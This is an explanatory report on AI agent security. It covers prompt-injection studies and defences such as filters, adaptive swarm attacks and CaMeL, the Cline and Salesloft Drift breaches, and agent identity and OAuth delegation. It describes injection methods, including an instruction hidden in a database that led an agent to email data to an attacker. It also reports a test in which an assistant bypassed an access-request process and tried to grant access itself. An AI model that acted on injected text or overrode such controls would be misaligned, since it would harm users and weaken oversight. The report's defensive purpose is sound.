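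Four of the twelve were filters, separate models that read incoming text and flag anything suspicious. Attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Successful attacks often looked harmless. One example is a note claiming that company policy requires staff to delete a temporary file after each calendar change. A filter strict enough to block such notes would also block a lot of ordinary office mail.

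Training models to ignore injected instructions did no better in that study. One such model, MetaSecAlign, had an attack success rate of 2% on the fixed attacks of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants text in tool results to divert agents from their tasks, but 96% against adaptive attacks. The attackers had some advantages that a stranger on GitHub would lack, including seeing the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of protection because they stop unsophisticated attacks with little overhead.

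Models have become much more resistant since then, and recent Gemini models fail less than 1% of the time on attacks collected in a public contest among human testers. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested whether that meant the problem was nearly solved. In each of 100 invented scenarios, a model used tools to carry out a user's request, and the attacker could add text to the last tool's result. The attacker won if the model then made a particular unrelated call, such as recording blood pressure readings while booking a tutoring session. Sixteen AI agents attacked each scenario together, sharing notes and their best attempts, with up to 320 tries in all.

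Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant model. It held out for the first 150 tries in 87 of the 100 scenarios and for all 320 in 66. The three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each held out in only one scenario. A company that runs its agents on an open-weight model should assume that a determined attacker will get through.

The scores also depended on which model ran the attack. Argon resisted every scenario for 150 tries when weaker Gemini models attacked, but lost 13 scenarios when Argon itself was the attacker. Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance fell from 73% to 34% when Argon replaced 3.8 Flash as the attacker. A model's score at release may therefore overstate how well it will resist attackers with better models a year later.

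Two features of the experiment make these results look worse than they would be in everyday use. The attackers' goals were harmless, so a model that would refuse to leak a password had less reason to refuse. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the defences that Google runs around its models. In a smaller test with those defences on, a weaker attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with only 25 tries per scenario.

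Some models protect their users by asking before they act. In the experiments in *Learning to Inject* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification, which broke a benchmark that expected it to act at once. Asking is useful when an employee is there to answer, but not when a triage job runs unattended overnight.

### Keeping three capabilities apart

Security engineers can also assume that an injection will sometimes succeed and limit the damage it can do. A simple rule is that an agent should have at most two of the following: untrusted input, access to private data or credentials, and the ability to act on the outside world. If a task needs all three, a person should approve the outside actions.

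Narisetty and colleagues trace part of this idea to Biba's integrity model, a much older theory in computer security. Under that model, a program that reads less trusted data drops to that data's level of trust and may no longer authorise actions that require a higher one. The rule also covers private data because a stranger's text can cause an agent that reads it to leak that data.

The Cline case shows that the rule is easy to apply too narrowly. The triage agent read strangers' text and could run commands that reached the internet. The only secret it held directly was an Anthropic API key, so a quick review might have rated it a minor risk. The publishing tokens were in a different job, but the agent could reach them through the shared cache. When deciding whether an agent has access to private data, a company needs to include everything the agent's outputs can influence.

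The table shows the original agent and three redesigned versions, each of which lacks one of the capabilities.

| Version of the triage agent | Untrusted input | Private data or credentials | Outside action | What a successful injection can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Cline ran it | Yes | Yes, through the cache | Yes | Publish software under Cline's name |
| Approved issues only | No | Yes | Yes | Nothing, unless a maintainer approves a hostile issue |
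| Isolated test machine | Yes | No | Yes | Misuse the machine and post under the agent's name |
| Private drafts | Yes | Yes | No | Mislead the maintainer who reads the draft |

In the second version, the agent runs only on issues a maintainer has read and approved. This is safe as long as the maintainer reads the whole text, including any attached logs and linked pages the agent will open. But it loses most of the benefit, since the agent was meant to spare maintainers the first reading.

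The third version lets the agent keep its shell, so it suits an agent that tries to reproduce bugs. The agent runs on a machine with no credentials and no shared cache, and a program outside the machine adds the API key to each request to the model provider. An attacker can still waste computing time or make the agent post bad advice under an official-looking name, so the project should limit which addresses the machine can contact and how often the agent can post.

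The last version would be useful if the agent needed to compare a public issue with customers' private crash reports. The agent can read both, but it can only write a draft for the maintainers and cannot reply publicly or access the internet. The software that displays the draft must also prevent leaks, because a page that automatically loads images could send private data out in an image's web address.

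Cline itself removed the triage agent, and it has said that any future automation will be read-only and have no shell.

### Separating planning from reading

The invoicing company's support agent breaks the rule by design because it combines public tickets with customer records and a public repository. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, tries to make this combination safe by controlling where each piece of data can go. The name is short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", where "capabilities" has a similar meaning to Hardy's, permissions attached to the thing being used.

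CaMeL divides the work between two models and an ordinary program, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe in *CaMeLoT*. The first model, the planner, sees the user's request and the list of tools, but never sees anything that the tools return. It writes the whole plan in advance as a short program in a restricted form of Python. For an employee who asks why the customer in ticket 4127 was charged the wrong tax, a simplified plan could be:

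```
ticket   = get_ticket(4127)
customer = read("Which customer is this about?", ticket)
rows     = run_query("tax settings", customer)
answer   = read("Explain the March tax", ticket, rows)
show_employee(answer)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, not a model, runs the plan line by line and makes the tool calls. `read` calls the second model, the quarantined reader. The reader reads the ticket but has no tools, and it can only return a value in a fixed form, such as a customer number. The interpreter stores that value as `customer` without passing it to the planner.

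Suppose the employee asks the same question about ticket 4128, which contains a request for the details of fifty other customers. The ticket may completely mislead the reader, but the plan has no step for looking up those customers, and the reader cannot add one. The reader can still return the wrong customer number, so an attacker could use the ticket to get another customer's tax settings.

The interpreter tags every value with its source and with the people who may read it, and any value calculated from others inherits their tags. Before each tool call, a short policy written by the company checks the tags and allows or refuses the call. One policy could require the customer number to come from the company's own record of who submitted the ticket. Another could refuse any change to the public repository that contains text derived from customer records. The second policy would stop the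 leak in the original example, but it would also block a legitimate fix if the reader had seen customer records while writing it, unless an employee approved the exception.

CaMeL's protections depend on the planner seeing only trusted text. Cline's job inserted the issue's title directly into the agent's instructions, so CaMeL would have treated the attacker's words as the user's request. The same happens if an employee pastes a suspicious email into the chat and asks for help with it.

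On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks while under attack, compared with 84% for the same model without it, according to figures cited by Narisetty and colleagues. No injection succeeded among the kinds of attack that CaMeL is meant to stop. However, CaMeL requires the models to process roughly 2.8 times as much text, which raises the bill by about the same factor.

Narisetty and colleagues warn that nearly all designs of this type have been tested only on fixed attacks, the method that made the earlier filters look strong. They ran an adaptive test of Progent, a simpler system that checks each tool call against a list of permitted ones. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written specifically to beat it succeeded 2.6% of the time. The test used one small model and one attack template, so it is only mild evidence. The case for CaMeL is stronger in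 principle, because the attacker's text never reaches the planner. But CaMeL's designers have shown that information can still leak indirectly, and the system also depends on the company writing a good policy.

### What later work found

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each of them uses it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it, and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. They hid an instruction in the database. The first two agents safely handled it as untrusted data, but the coordinator then put the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted instructions. The notification agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed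 it to the attacker.

The Cline attack worked similarly, because the nightly job treated files from the cache as its own even though a job open to strangers could have written them. In both cases, one part of the system passed something to another without the information about where it came from.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately, with the data keeping its tags. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it alone, and 0.0% with the fix. The step from 0.2% to 0.0% understates the fix's value because the benchmark's attacks were not designed to exploit the gap between agents. The one attack designed to do so succeeded without the fix. The fix reduced the number of tasks completed, though only modestly for the strongest models.

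Nikolaou and colleagues address a different weakness in CaMeL, which checks each tool call only when the plan reaches it. If a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, CaMeL might carry out a long investigation and then block the last step because nobody had approved it. Their system, CaMeLoT, maps every path the plan could take and checks the company's rules on all of them before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planner gets that path as feedback and can add the missing approval step. The check is deliberately cautious about loops, so it sometimes rejects safe plans, and rules that depend on actual values can be checked only when the plan runs.

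The hardest case so far is an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner has to prepare for every window that might appear, so plans in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) needed about ten times as many tool calls and branches as those for the AgentDojo benchmark. About half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. With this design, larger commercial models kept at most 57% of their normal performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. The design also allowed a new attack, in which a misleading screen makes the agent follow a legitimate branch of the plan at the wrong moment.

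*Learning to Inject* criticises designs that fix the plan in advance because they give up the flexibility that makes agents useful. That loss matters little for sorting issues, which takes the same steps every time. A fixed script can have a model without tools read each issue and pick a label from a list. If Cline had sorted issues this way, without a planner or a shell, the worst result of an injection would have been a wrong label. The invoicing company's request to find out what went wrong with an invoice is much harder to plan for in advance. The company would probably do better to let the agent investigate freely, with read-only access to one customer's records, and have an employee approve anything that goes into the public repository.

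## Stolen agent credentials: the Salesloft Drift breach of August 2025

In August 2025, an intruder stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat product that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. With the tokens, the intruder did not have to trick the agent into misusing its access, as an attacker using prompt injection would. Drift's owner, Salesloft, sells software for sales teams. Many companies using Drift had connected it through OAuth to Salesforce, the online service where they kept customer records and support tickets.

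### How the intruder got the tokens

Salesloft hired Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, to investigate, and posted the findings in stages on its Trust Center. The intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. They downloaded source code, added a guest user and set up automated jobs. They also searched for stored secrets using personal access tokens, which let a program act as a particular GitHub user. They then got into Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment and took the OAuth tokens that customers had granted to Drift.

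Salesloft did not explain in these statements how the intruder first entered the GitHub account. The earliest suspicious activity Mandiant found was on 22 March, more than four months before the theft of customer data began.

Each customer had approved its own connection to Drift, but Salesloft held the tokens for all of them, so one break-in exposed every connected customer. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, and the site reported that 22 companies had confirmed by September that they were affected. The hacking group ShinyHunters later claimed 1.5 billion records from 760 companies, TechRadar reported, but nobody has verified that figure. Most likely, about 700 organisations were exposed and an unknown share of them lost data.

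### What the intruder searched for

On 26 August, Google's threat-intelligence team published *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which describes large exports from customers' Salesforce systems between 8 August and at least 18 August. The intruder queried support cases, customer accounts, user lists and sales opportunities, then searched the copied data for passwords, AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the intruder's main aim was to collect credentials for other systems.

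Support cases are a good place to look for credentials because customers paste in whatever might help solve their problem. Cloudflare (2025), which protects and speeds up websites, reconstructed its own breach from the logs that remained. The intruder first logged in to its Salesforce system on 12 August. Over the next four days, they counted records, studied how the support team handled cases and checked how many requests Salesforce would accept. On 17 August, they copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft.

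Cloudflare then searched the same text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced all of them and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. The tokens were there even though Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put secrets in support cases, so a company can't rely on its rules to keep credentials out of its tickets.

### Revoking the tokens

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce. Cloudflare heard about the breach on 23 August, six days after the intruder copied its data.

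The first revocation did not cover all the stolen tokens. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift's email feature and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September. It also replaced the keys that identified Drift to other services, which cancelled the affected OAuth tokens. Customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to cancel those keys themselves.

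SpyCloud, a security company, was also breached even though it had stopped using Salesloft. Trend Micro takes this as a sign that nobody had deactivated SpyCloud's token.

### Why a stolen token works

An employee enters a password, and any second proof of identity, only when connecting an application through OAuth. The service then gives the application an access token and often a refresh token, which the application uses to get new access tokens without asking the employee again. After that, the service usually checks only the token. The intruder held both kinds of token and so bypassed multi-factor authentication, as Konthalapally points out in *When OAuth Tokens Go Rogue*.

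Salesforce received valid requests from an approved application. Cloudflare's endpoint software and firewall were of little use because the data went from Salesforce to the intruder's rented servers without crossing Cloudflare's network.

The requests did differ from Drift's normal traffic in their source addresses. Drift used a fixed list of internet addresses, while the intruder connected from other cloud servers and through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Okta, which sells sign-in software, had set its Salesforce system to accept connections only from approved addresses. The intruder tried to use Okta's Drift token and failed. In *The Salesloft incident*, Okta calls this restriction the most important control that prevented a breach.

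The same setting could have helped any customer, but it works only if the intruder is outside the supplier's systems. This intruder had been inside Drift's AWS environment and might have been able to send requests from an approved address there.

### Tokens, permissions and lifetime

A company can roughly compare the exposure from different designs by multiplying the number of tokens, the permissions each one carries and how long each one works. For example, a connector that serves 700 customers might hold one token for each. The 700 is illustrative, since Google's figure covers organisations that were potentially affected. The company can count permissions as the types of record a token can read, which would be four for cases, accounts, users and opportunities.

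| Design | Tokens | Record types | Days each token works | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, long-lived | 700 | 4 | 365 | 1,022,000 |
| Cases only, long-lived | 700 | 1 | 365 | 255,500 |
| Broad, one day | 700 | 4 | 1 | 2,800 |
| Cases only, one day | 700 | 1 | 1 | 700 |

The product overstates the benefit of short token lifetimes. The export from Cloudflare took three minutes, so a thief with a fresh one-day token could have copied just as much. Short lifetimes mainly help when a thief finds an old token or needs several days to prepare, as the intruder at Cloudflare apparently did. They help little if the thief also has the refresh token or can keep collecting new tokens from the supplier.

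Narrower permissions help in all of these situations. If a website chat tool could create support cases but not read old ones, a stolen token would reveal no old cases, however long it lasted. However, the tool could not tell a returning visitor what had happened to an earlier request. An hourly limit on the number of records it can read would keep that feature and still prevent a bulk export. Some newer designs issue a separate token for each task, so each token has fewer permissions and a shorter life.

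Customers can limit what their own token permits and can revoke it, even though they cannot control how many tokens a supplier stores in one place.

### Was this an AI security failure?

Drift's use of AI played no part in the known attack. Investigators describe stolen tokens, not messages that manipulated the chatbot, and a scheduling tool or mailing-list service with the same permissions would have exposed the same data. A few months later, attackers compromised Gainsight, a maker of customer-management software. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that the controls that had protected Okta in August protected it again. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026) concludes that AI magnifies existing problems with software credentials rather than creating an entirely new kind of identity.

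This objection is right about Drift, and ordinary controls on integrations would have prevented much of the damage. But agents make those controls harder to apply.

A chat connector's permissions are easier to narrow than those of an agent with an open-ended task, because the connector's developer can list every request it makes. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, but rarely reach that point.

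An agent's behaviour also varies more, so even a bulk export of support cases might be part of its job. A commentary in SC Media argues that fixed credentials were acceptable when a service did only what its programmers had coded, and that this is not true of agents.

Agents also have more connections, and employees can add them without the IT department's help. Each connection leaves another token with a supplier or in the company's own software, where a malicious package could copy it.

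### Surveys of agent credentials in 2026

Most figures on agent credentials come from companies that sell products for managing or protecting them. The most direct evidence on how many agents organisations have comes from Nudge Security, which analysed records from its customers' systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026), the median organisation with at least one agent had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. Nudge's customers may not be typical, but these figures don't depend on managers' estimates.

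Nudge found that agents often use the OAuth grant or API key of the employee who created them. An agent built by a sales manager can then reach everything the manager can, and the logs record its actions under the manager's name. The grants last until someone revokes them.

Larger counts are less informative about agents. Palo Alto Networks' *Identity Security Landscape* (2026), a survey of more than 2,900 security decision-makers, reports 109 machine identities for every human one, but that category covers far more than agents. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, surveyed over 500 professionals and found that non-human identities had increased at 76% of organisations. The headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* presents this as a 76% increase in the number of identities, which is a different claim. The SANS survey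 also found that 74% of organisations used agents or automations that need credentials.

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) is the fullest survey on permissions. Baron works for the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, but Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the work and helped write the questions. Of 228 respondents, 74% agreed that agents often get more access than they need, though most of them agreed only "somewhat" and the question's wording encouraged agreement. Excess access isn't unique to agents, since 96% of Palo Alto Networks' respondents said the same about people.

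Baron's questions about actual practice are more useful. When asked how their agents identify themselves, 43% of respondents said agents use shared service accounts and 31% said agents use a human's identity (they could give several answers). A third didn't know how often their organisation replaced agents' credentials, and another 9% said rarely or never. According to Baron's summary, 68% cannot clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's, but the detailed results show only that 32% could do so "very clearly", so some of the 68% may be able to do it fairly well.

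It seems common for access to outlast its purpose, as SpyCloud's apparently did. Delinea, which sells access controls, found that 42% of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when its session ended, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026).

Estimates of how often agents cause security incidents are less reliable. In a Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey of 418 people, paid for by the agent security company Token Security, 65% of organisations reported an agent-related incident in the past year. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, paid for by the AI security company Zenity, the figure was 47%. The two surveys may have reached different kinds of organisation or defined incidents differently. In SpyCloud's survey of 750 security professionals, non-human identities accounted for 31%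 of intrusions and social engineering for 17%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NHIs Now the Number One Corporate Entry Point for Hackers*. Non-human identities include ordinary service accounts and API keys, so the 31% figure doesn't show how many intrusions involved an agent.

The invoicing company can get better figures from its own systems. For each service that holds customer data, an administrator can list the connected applications and agents, along with whose access each one uses, what it can read and when it last read any data. The company can then revoke unused connections and ask the owners of the others why they need every record.

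## Giving each agent its own identity: the NIST proposal of 2026

When agents borrow employees' logins or share a service account, the invoicing company can't see which agent made a request. It also can't cut off one agent without cutting off the employee or the other programs on the account. Giving each agent its own identity solves both problems. In 2026, the cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, proposed a project to show how companies could do this with mostly existing standards.

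### The concept paper

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides explaining how it built them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined an NCCoE project on agent identity and authorization on 5 February and asked for comments by 2 April. The paper is a plan with a list of questions and imposes no requirements.

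The NIST proposal suggests three settings for a demonstration. In the first, agents help staff with everyday work such as managing calendars and drafting policy documents. In the second, agents analyse security data and recommend or take action, which is riskier because the data is sensitive. In the third, agents write and deploy software. The invoicing company's support agent would fit partly in the first setting and partly in the third. The project leaves out agents from unknown outside parties, at least at first, because a company has more control over agents it runs itself.

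The paper names six standards that the project might use.

| Standard | What it does | Possible use for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Connects agents to tools and data | Calling the ticket, database and repository servers |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Issues tokens with limited permissions | Getting a token that only reads tickets |
| OpenID Connect | Tells an application who has signed in | Confirming which employee is asking |
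| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Give running programs cryptographic identities | Proving that the caller is the support agent |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes accounts across systems | Removing the agent's accounts when the company retires it |
| Next Generation Access Control | Expresses access rules as a graph of users, resources and their attributes | Limiting the agent to tickets assigned to one team |

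Much is still unsettled. Booth and colleagues ask which facts an agent's identity should include, whether it should last or exist only for one task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware or software. On authorisation, they ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, and what should happen when an agent combines records it could read into an answer that the user may not be entitled to see. For audit, they want logs that reveal any tampering and link each action to the person who authorised it.

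The paper's last two questions are how to prevent prompt injection and how to limit the damage after it happens. The six standards mainly help limit the damage, since none of them involves examining the text of a ticket. The paper also lists tracking the origin of prompts and data as an area to explore. Such tracking is close to the tags CaMeL attaches to values, but none of the six standards provides it.

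### What NIST has published since

NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a conference session scheduled for 10 November. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a summary of the comments and an online hub for further material. NIST now takes feedback on a rolling basis and has yet to publish a draft project description. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.)

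Two blog posts give a better idea of where the project is heading. NIST's *Back to the Future*, published on 27 August, draws on the comments to describe five bad habits. People share their own passwords with agents, give them keys that never expire, grant them broad access, run them under local user accounts and rely too heavily on human approval. The post compares an agent that keeps asking for approval to an attacker who sends so many sign-in prompts that the victim eventually taps "allow".

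The second post, on 27 October, sets out ten design principles. Under these principles, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), every agent should have an identity that is separate from its users' and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its own actions. NIST plans demonstrations and a practice guide, and acknowledges that current standards do not fully meet every principle. For now, companies that need agent identities have principles and a list of standards to work from, but no NIST design to copy.

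### Workload identity: proving which program is calling

A program usually proves its identity with a stored secret, and anyone who copies the secret can impersonate the program. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard for workload identity, in which a running program receives a short-lived credential after a check of what it is and where it runs. SPIRE is software that implements SPIFFE.

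The company first registers the programs it expects to run. An entry might state that the support agent runs from a particular software image, under a particular system account, on two named servers. When the agent starts, it requests an identity from the SPIRE software on its machine. SPIRE uses the operating system to look up which program made the request and compares the result with the register. If they match, SPIRE issues a certificate that identifies the program as `support-agent`, and replaces the certificate before it expires. Developers don't need to put a password in the agent's settings, and other services can verify the certificate without sharing a secret with the agent.

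SPIFFE identifies the program, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its model and standing instructions. If someone changes either, a registration that covers only the program would still match. The same program may also handle requests from many employees at once under one name, so the company still needs a way to record whom the agent is working for and what it may do for them.

### Token exchange: one delegation in full

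OAuth token exchange, defined in the RFC 8693 standard, lets a program exchange the tokens it holds for a new one. The program sends the authorization server a subject token, which identifies the person it is working for, and an actor token, which identifies the program itself. The new token can identify both the person and the program.

Suppose Ana, a support employee, asks the company's AI agent to explain the tax on the invoice in ticket 4127. Ana is allowed to read and change invoices and issue refunds. The company lets the agent read and change invoices but not issue refunds. To explain the tax, the agent only needs to read the invoice.

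The support application already has a token for Ana from when she signed in, and the agent has its own identity from SPIRE. It sends both to the authorization server and asks for permission to read from the invoice service. The server checks both tokens and grants only what Ana may do, the agent may do and the task needs:

{read, write, refund} ∩ {read, write} ∩ {read} = {read}

Somewhat simplified, the new token contains:

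```
{
  "sub":   "ana",
  "act":   { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "aud":   "invoice-service",
  "scope": "read",
  "exp":   "10:05"
}
```

The `sub` field names the user, and `act` names the agent acting for her. The `aud` (audience) field names the one service that should accept the token, `scope` lists the permissions, and `exp` gives the expiry time. If a hidden instruction in the ticket leads the agent to request a refund, the invoice service rejects the request because the token only allows reading. If someone steals the token and presents it to the customer database, the database rejects it because it was issued for a different service.

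RFC 8693 lets each company decide which permissions the server grants, so the overlap in this example is the company's own rule. The weakest part of that rule is the third limit, the task's needs, without which the token would also have carried permission to change invoices. Ana's and the agent's permissions are on record before the request arrives, but somebody has to decide that explaining a tax charge requires only reading. If the model decides this after reading the ticket, whoever wrote the ticket can influence the decision. The support application can set the scope more safely from Ana's request, before the agent opens the ticket.

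### Delegating to a second agent

The support agent may need help from a tax agent that the company built for its finance department. Finance staff use the tax agent to look up rules, correct invoices and issue refunds, so it has permission to do all three.

The support agent gets a token addressed to the tax agent, limited to reading, and sends it along with the question. The tax agent presents that token and its own identity to the authorization server and asks for a token for the tax records. It receives:

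```
{
  "sub":   "ana",
  "act":   { "sub": "tax-agent",
             "act": { "sub": "support-agent" } },
  "aud":   "tax-records",
  "scope": "read",
  "exp":   "10:05"
}
```

The outer `act` names the agent making the current call, and the inner `act` names the agent that passed it the work. When the tax-records service logs the request, an investigator can see that the tax agent read a record at 10:02 at the request of the support agent, which was working for Ana.

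The authorization server has to start from the permissions in the token that the tax agent received. If it instead used all the permissions that Ana and the tax agent share, which are read, write and refund, the support agent could get a refund issued by asking the tax agent, even though it may not issue refunds itself. Security engineers use the term attenuation for the rule that permissions can only shrink along a chain of agents.

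Under RFC 8693, a service bases access decisions on the token's main fields and the current actor, and treats earlier agents in the chain as information only, so the authorization server has to narrow permissions at each token exchange. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as one way to carry authorization details along a chain of agents and narrow them at each step.

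The record also leaves out what the agents wrote to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues staged an attack in which one agent passed a hidden instruction to another. A delegation record could have listed the correct user and agents throughout that attack.

### What the MCP rules cover

The Model Context Protocol follows the draft OAuth 2.1 standard. It forbids accepting or forwarding tokens meant for another service, which protects the connection between client and server well if the operator turns authorisation on.

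The next connection, from the server to the database, is much less settled. The server needs a separate credential for it and could get one through token exchange, which would keep Ana's name attached to the query. But MCP doesn't require this. The invoicing company's database server uses one service account for everybody and still conforms to MCP, although this removes Ana's name from the query, where it would be most useful.

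MCP permissions also tend to be broad. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), describes the MCP rules as standardising coarse scopes, while newer research designs tie permission to particular operations. A scope such as `tickets:read` covers every ticket. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can limit a token to one action on one resource, such as reading ticket 4127. Both the authorization server and the ticket system have to support the extension.

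Another MCP feature, elicitation, lets a server ask the user for more information during a task. A malicious server could use it to ask for a password, and an agent with that password can impersonate the user. NIST points out that MCP warns against requesting sensitive information this way.

### Token lifetime and revocation

Suppose an agent makes 10 calls a minute with a token that lasts 60 minutes, and an attacker steals the token as soon as the server issues it. If the services check only the signature and expiry time, an attacker calling at the same rate can make up to 600 calls, even if the company discovers the theft and revokes the token two minutes later. The table shows how many calls the attacker could make under other designs, assuming the same rate and no token renewal.

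| Token lifetime | When services recheck the token | Calls before it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | Never | 600 |
| 5 minutes | Never | 50 |
| 60 minutes | Every 30 seconds | Up to 25 |
| 60 minutes | On every call | 20 |

A service can verify a signed token without contacting another server, which is fast but doesn't show whether the token has been revoked. To check that, the service has to query the authorization server, which adds a short delay and means the agents stop working if that server goes down. A company might accept these drawbacks for refunds and customer records and use short-lived tokens elsewhere.

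Rechecking only helps once somebody has noticed the problem. The number of calls can also be a poor measure of harm, because a single export can copy many records, as happened at Cloudflare. The invoice service should therefore limit how many records one call can return.

A short token lifetime protects better against a thief who has copied a token than against someone who has hijacked the agent. The hijacked agent still runs the registered program, so it can keep getting new tokens until the company cancels its identity. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, the technology chief of KloudStax, warns against leaving a refresh token beside a short-lived one and recommends tying each short-lived token to the machine that requested it. DPoP (Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession) does something similar by making the caller prove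 on each request that it holds a private key. This works only if the thief can't reach the key, so DPoP adds little if the thief controls the agent's machine.

Delegation makes revocation harder. If the company cancels the support agent's identity after that agent has handed work to the tax agent, the tax agent's token remains valid. Cancelling the tax agent as well would stop the finance department's work. Zhou and Zhang describe a design called VERA that revokes single links between agents. A shared agent keeps its access as long as another independent chain of authorisation supports it, so the company could cut the link from the support agent to the tax agent and keep the one from finance.

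### Acting as the user or as a separate agent

Token exchange can also result in impersonation. If the support agent sends only Ana's token, the server can return a token that names only Ana, and the invoice service then treats the agent as Ana. Many agents impersonate their users, usually because they have the user's password or run under the user's account.

| Arrangement | What the agent can do | Name in the log | How to stop the agent |
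|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's login | Everything Ana can | Ana | Lock Ana's account |
| Shared service account | Everything the account can, for any employee | The account | Replace the credential for every program that uses it |
| Own identity plus Ana's | What both may do | Ana and the agent | Cancel the agent's identity |

People are tempted to lend an agent more authority partly because it tries to be helpful. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an assistant that could file requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Without any attacker or hidden instruction, the agent skipped the request and tried to grant the access directly. With a borrowed administrator account, it might have succeeded, and the log would have shown an ordinary grant by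 an administrator.

Thakker rules out borrowing a person's login, but he doesn't think every request has to name a person. An agent that sorts tickets works for the whole business and can act under its own identity alone, with permission to read the queue and change labels. An agent that changes a company's servers usually works for one engineer, so its requests should carry both its own identity and the engineer's, and it should be able to propose changes but not apply them. The invoicing company's support agent does both kinds of work, so the company could give it one identity for sorting the queue and another for answering Ana.

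Officials who run government systems hold a similar view. According to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026), Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said he would not want to give an agent his own privileges or roles.

Separate identities take more work to set up, and some systems can't use them. An older service that accepts only one fixed API key can't identify each agent separately. The company can keep that key in a proxy, a program between the agent and the service that adds the key to each request without exposing it to the agent. Thakker warns that a proxy that adds the key to any request the agent makes is itself a confused deputy. The proxy needs to check which agent is calling and limit where each one can send requests. If all the agents share one key, the proxy also has to keep its own log, because the service can't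 tell which agent made a request.

The most common exception is probably the coding agent on a developer's laptop, which often runs under the developer's own account. NIST expects these local agents to remain in use because they are convenient. It suggests confining them to a sandbox, a restricted environment where they can run commands without reaching the rest of the machine. Consumer services have a harder problem, since an online shop often can't distinguish a customer from an agent using the customer's password.

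### Central providers and decentralised identifiers

In all these examples, the company's sign-in system confirms the identities of Ana and her agents. This works well inside one company, which already knows its staff and can cancel an identity in one place. It works less well when the support agent needs to contact an agent at the company's bank, because the bank has no reason to trust the invoicing company's register.

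Some commenters on the paper asked NIST to look beyond central providers. In *Re*, astral100 (2026) asks NIST to include decentralised identifiers (DIDs), a web standard for identifiers that don't depend on one central provider. The owner of a DID controls a private key, and anyone can look up the matching public key to check that a message came from the owner. Commenters from the identity industry have a commercial interest in NIST's choice. For example, SpruceID, which submitted *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), builds tools for verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that an issuer gives to a person or program to show to others.

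A decentralised identifier (DID) shows that a message came from whoever holds a particular key. The bank also needs to know that the key belongs to the invoicing company's agent and that the company lets the agent ask about payments. Someone the bank trusts has to sign a statement saying so, and someone has to be able to withdraw it. With DIDs, someone still has to vouch for agents, though the job is spread out. Inside a single company, DIDs add little to what the sign-in system already does. They help more when many organisations need to recognise one another's agents, but Booth and colleagues left outside agents from untrusted sources for later.

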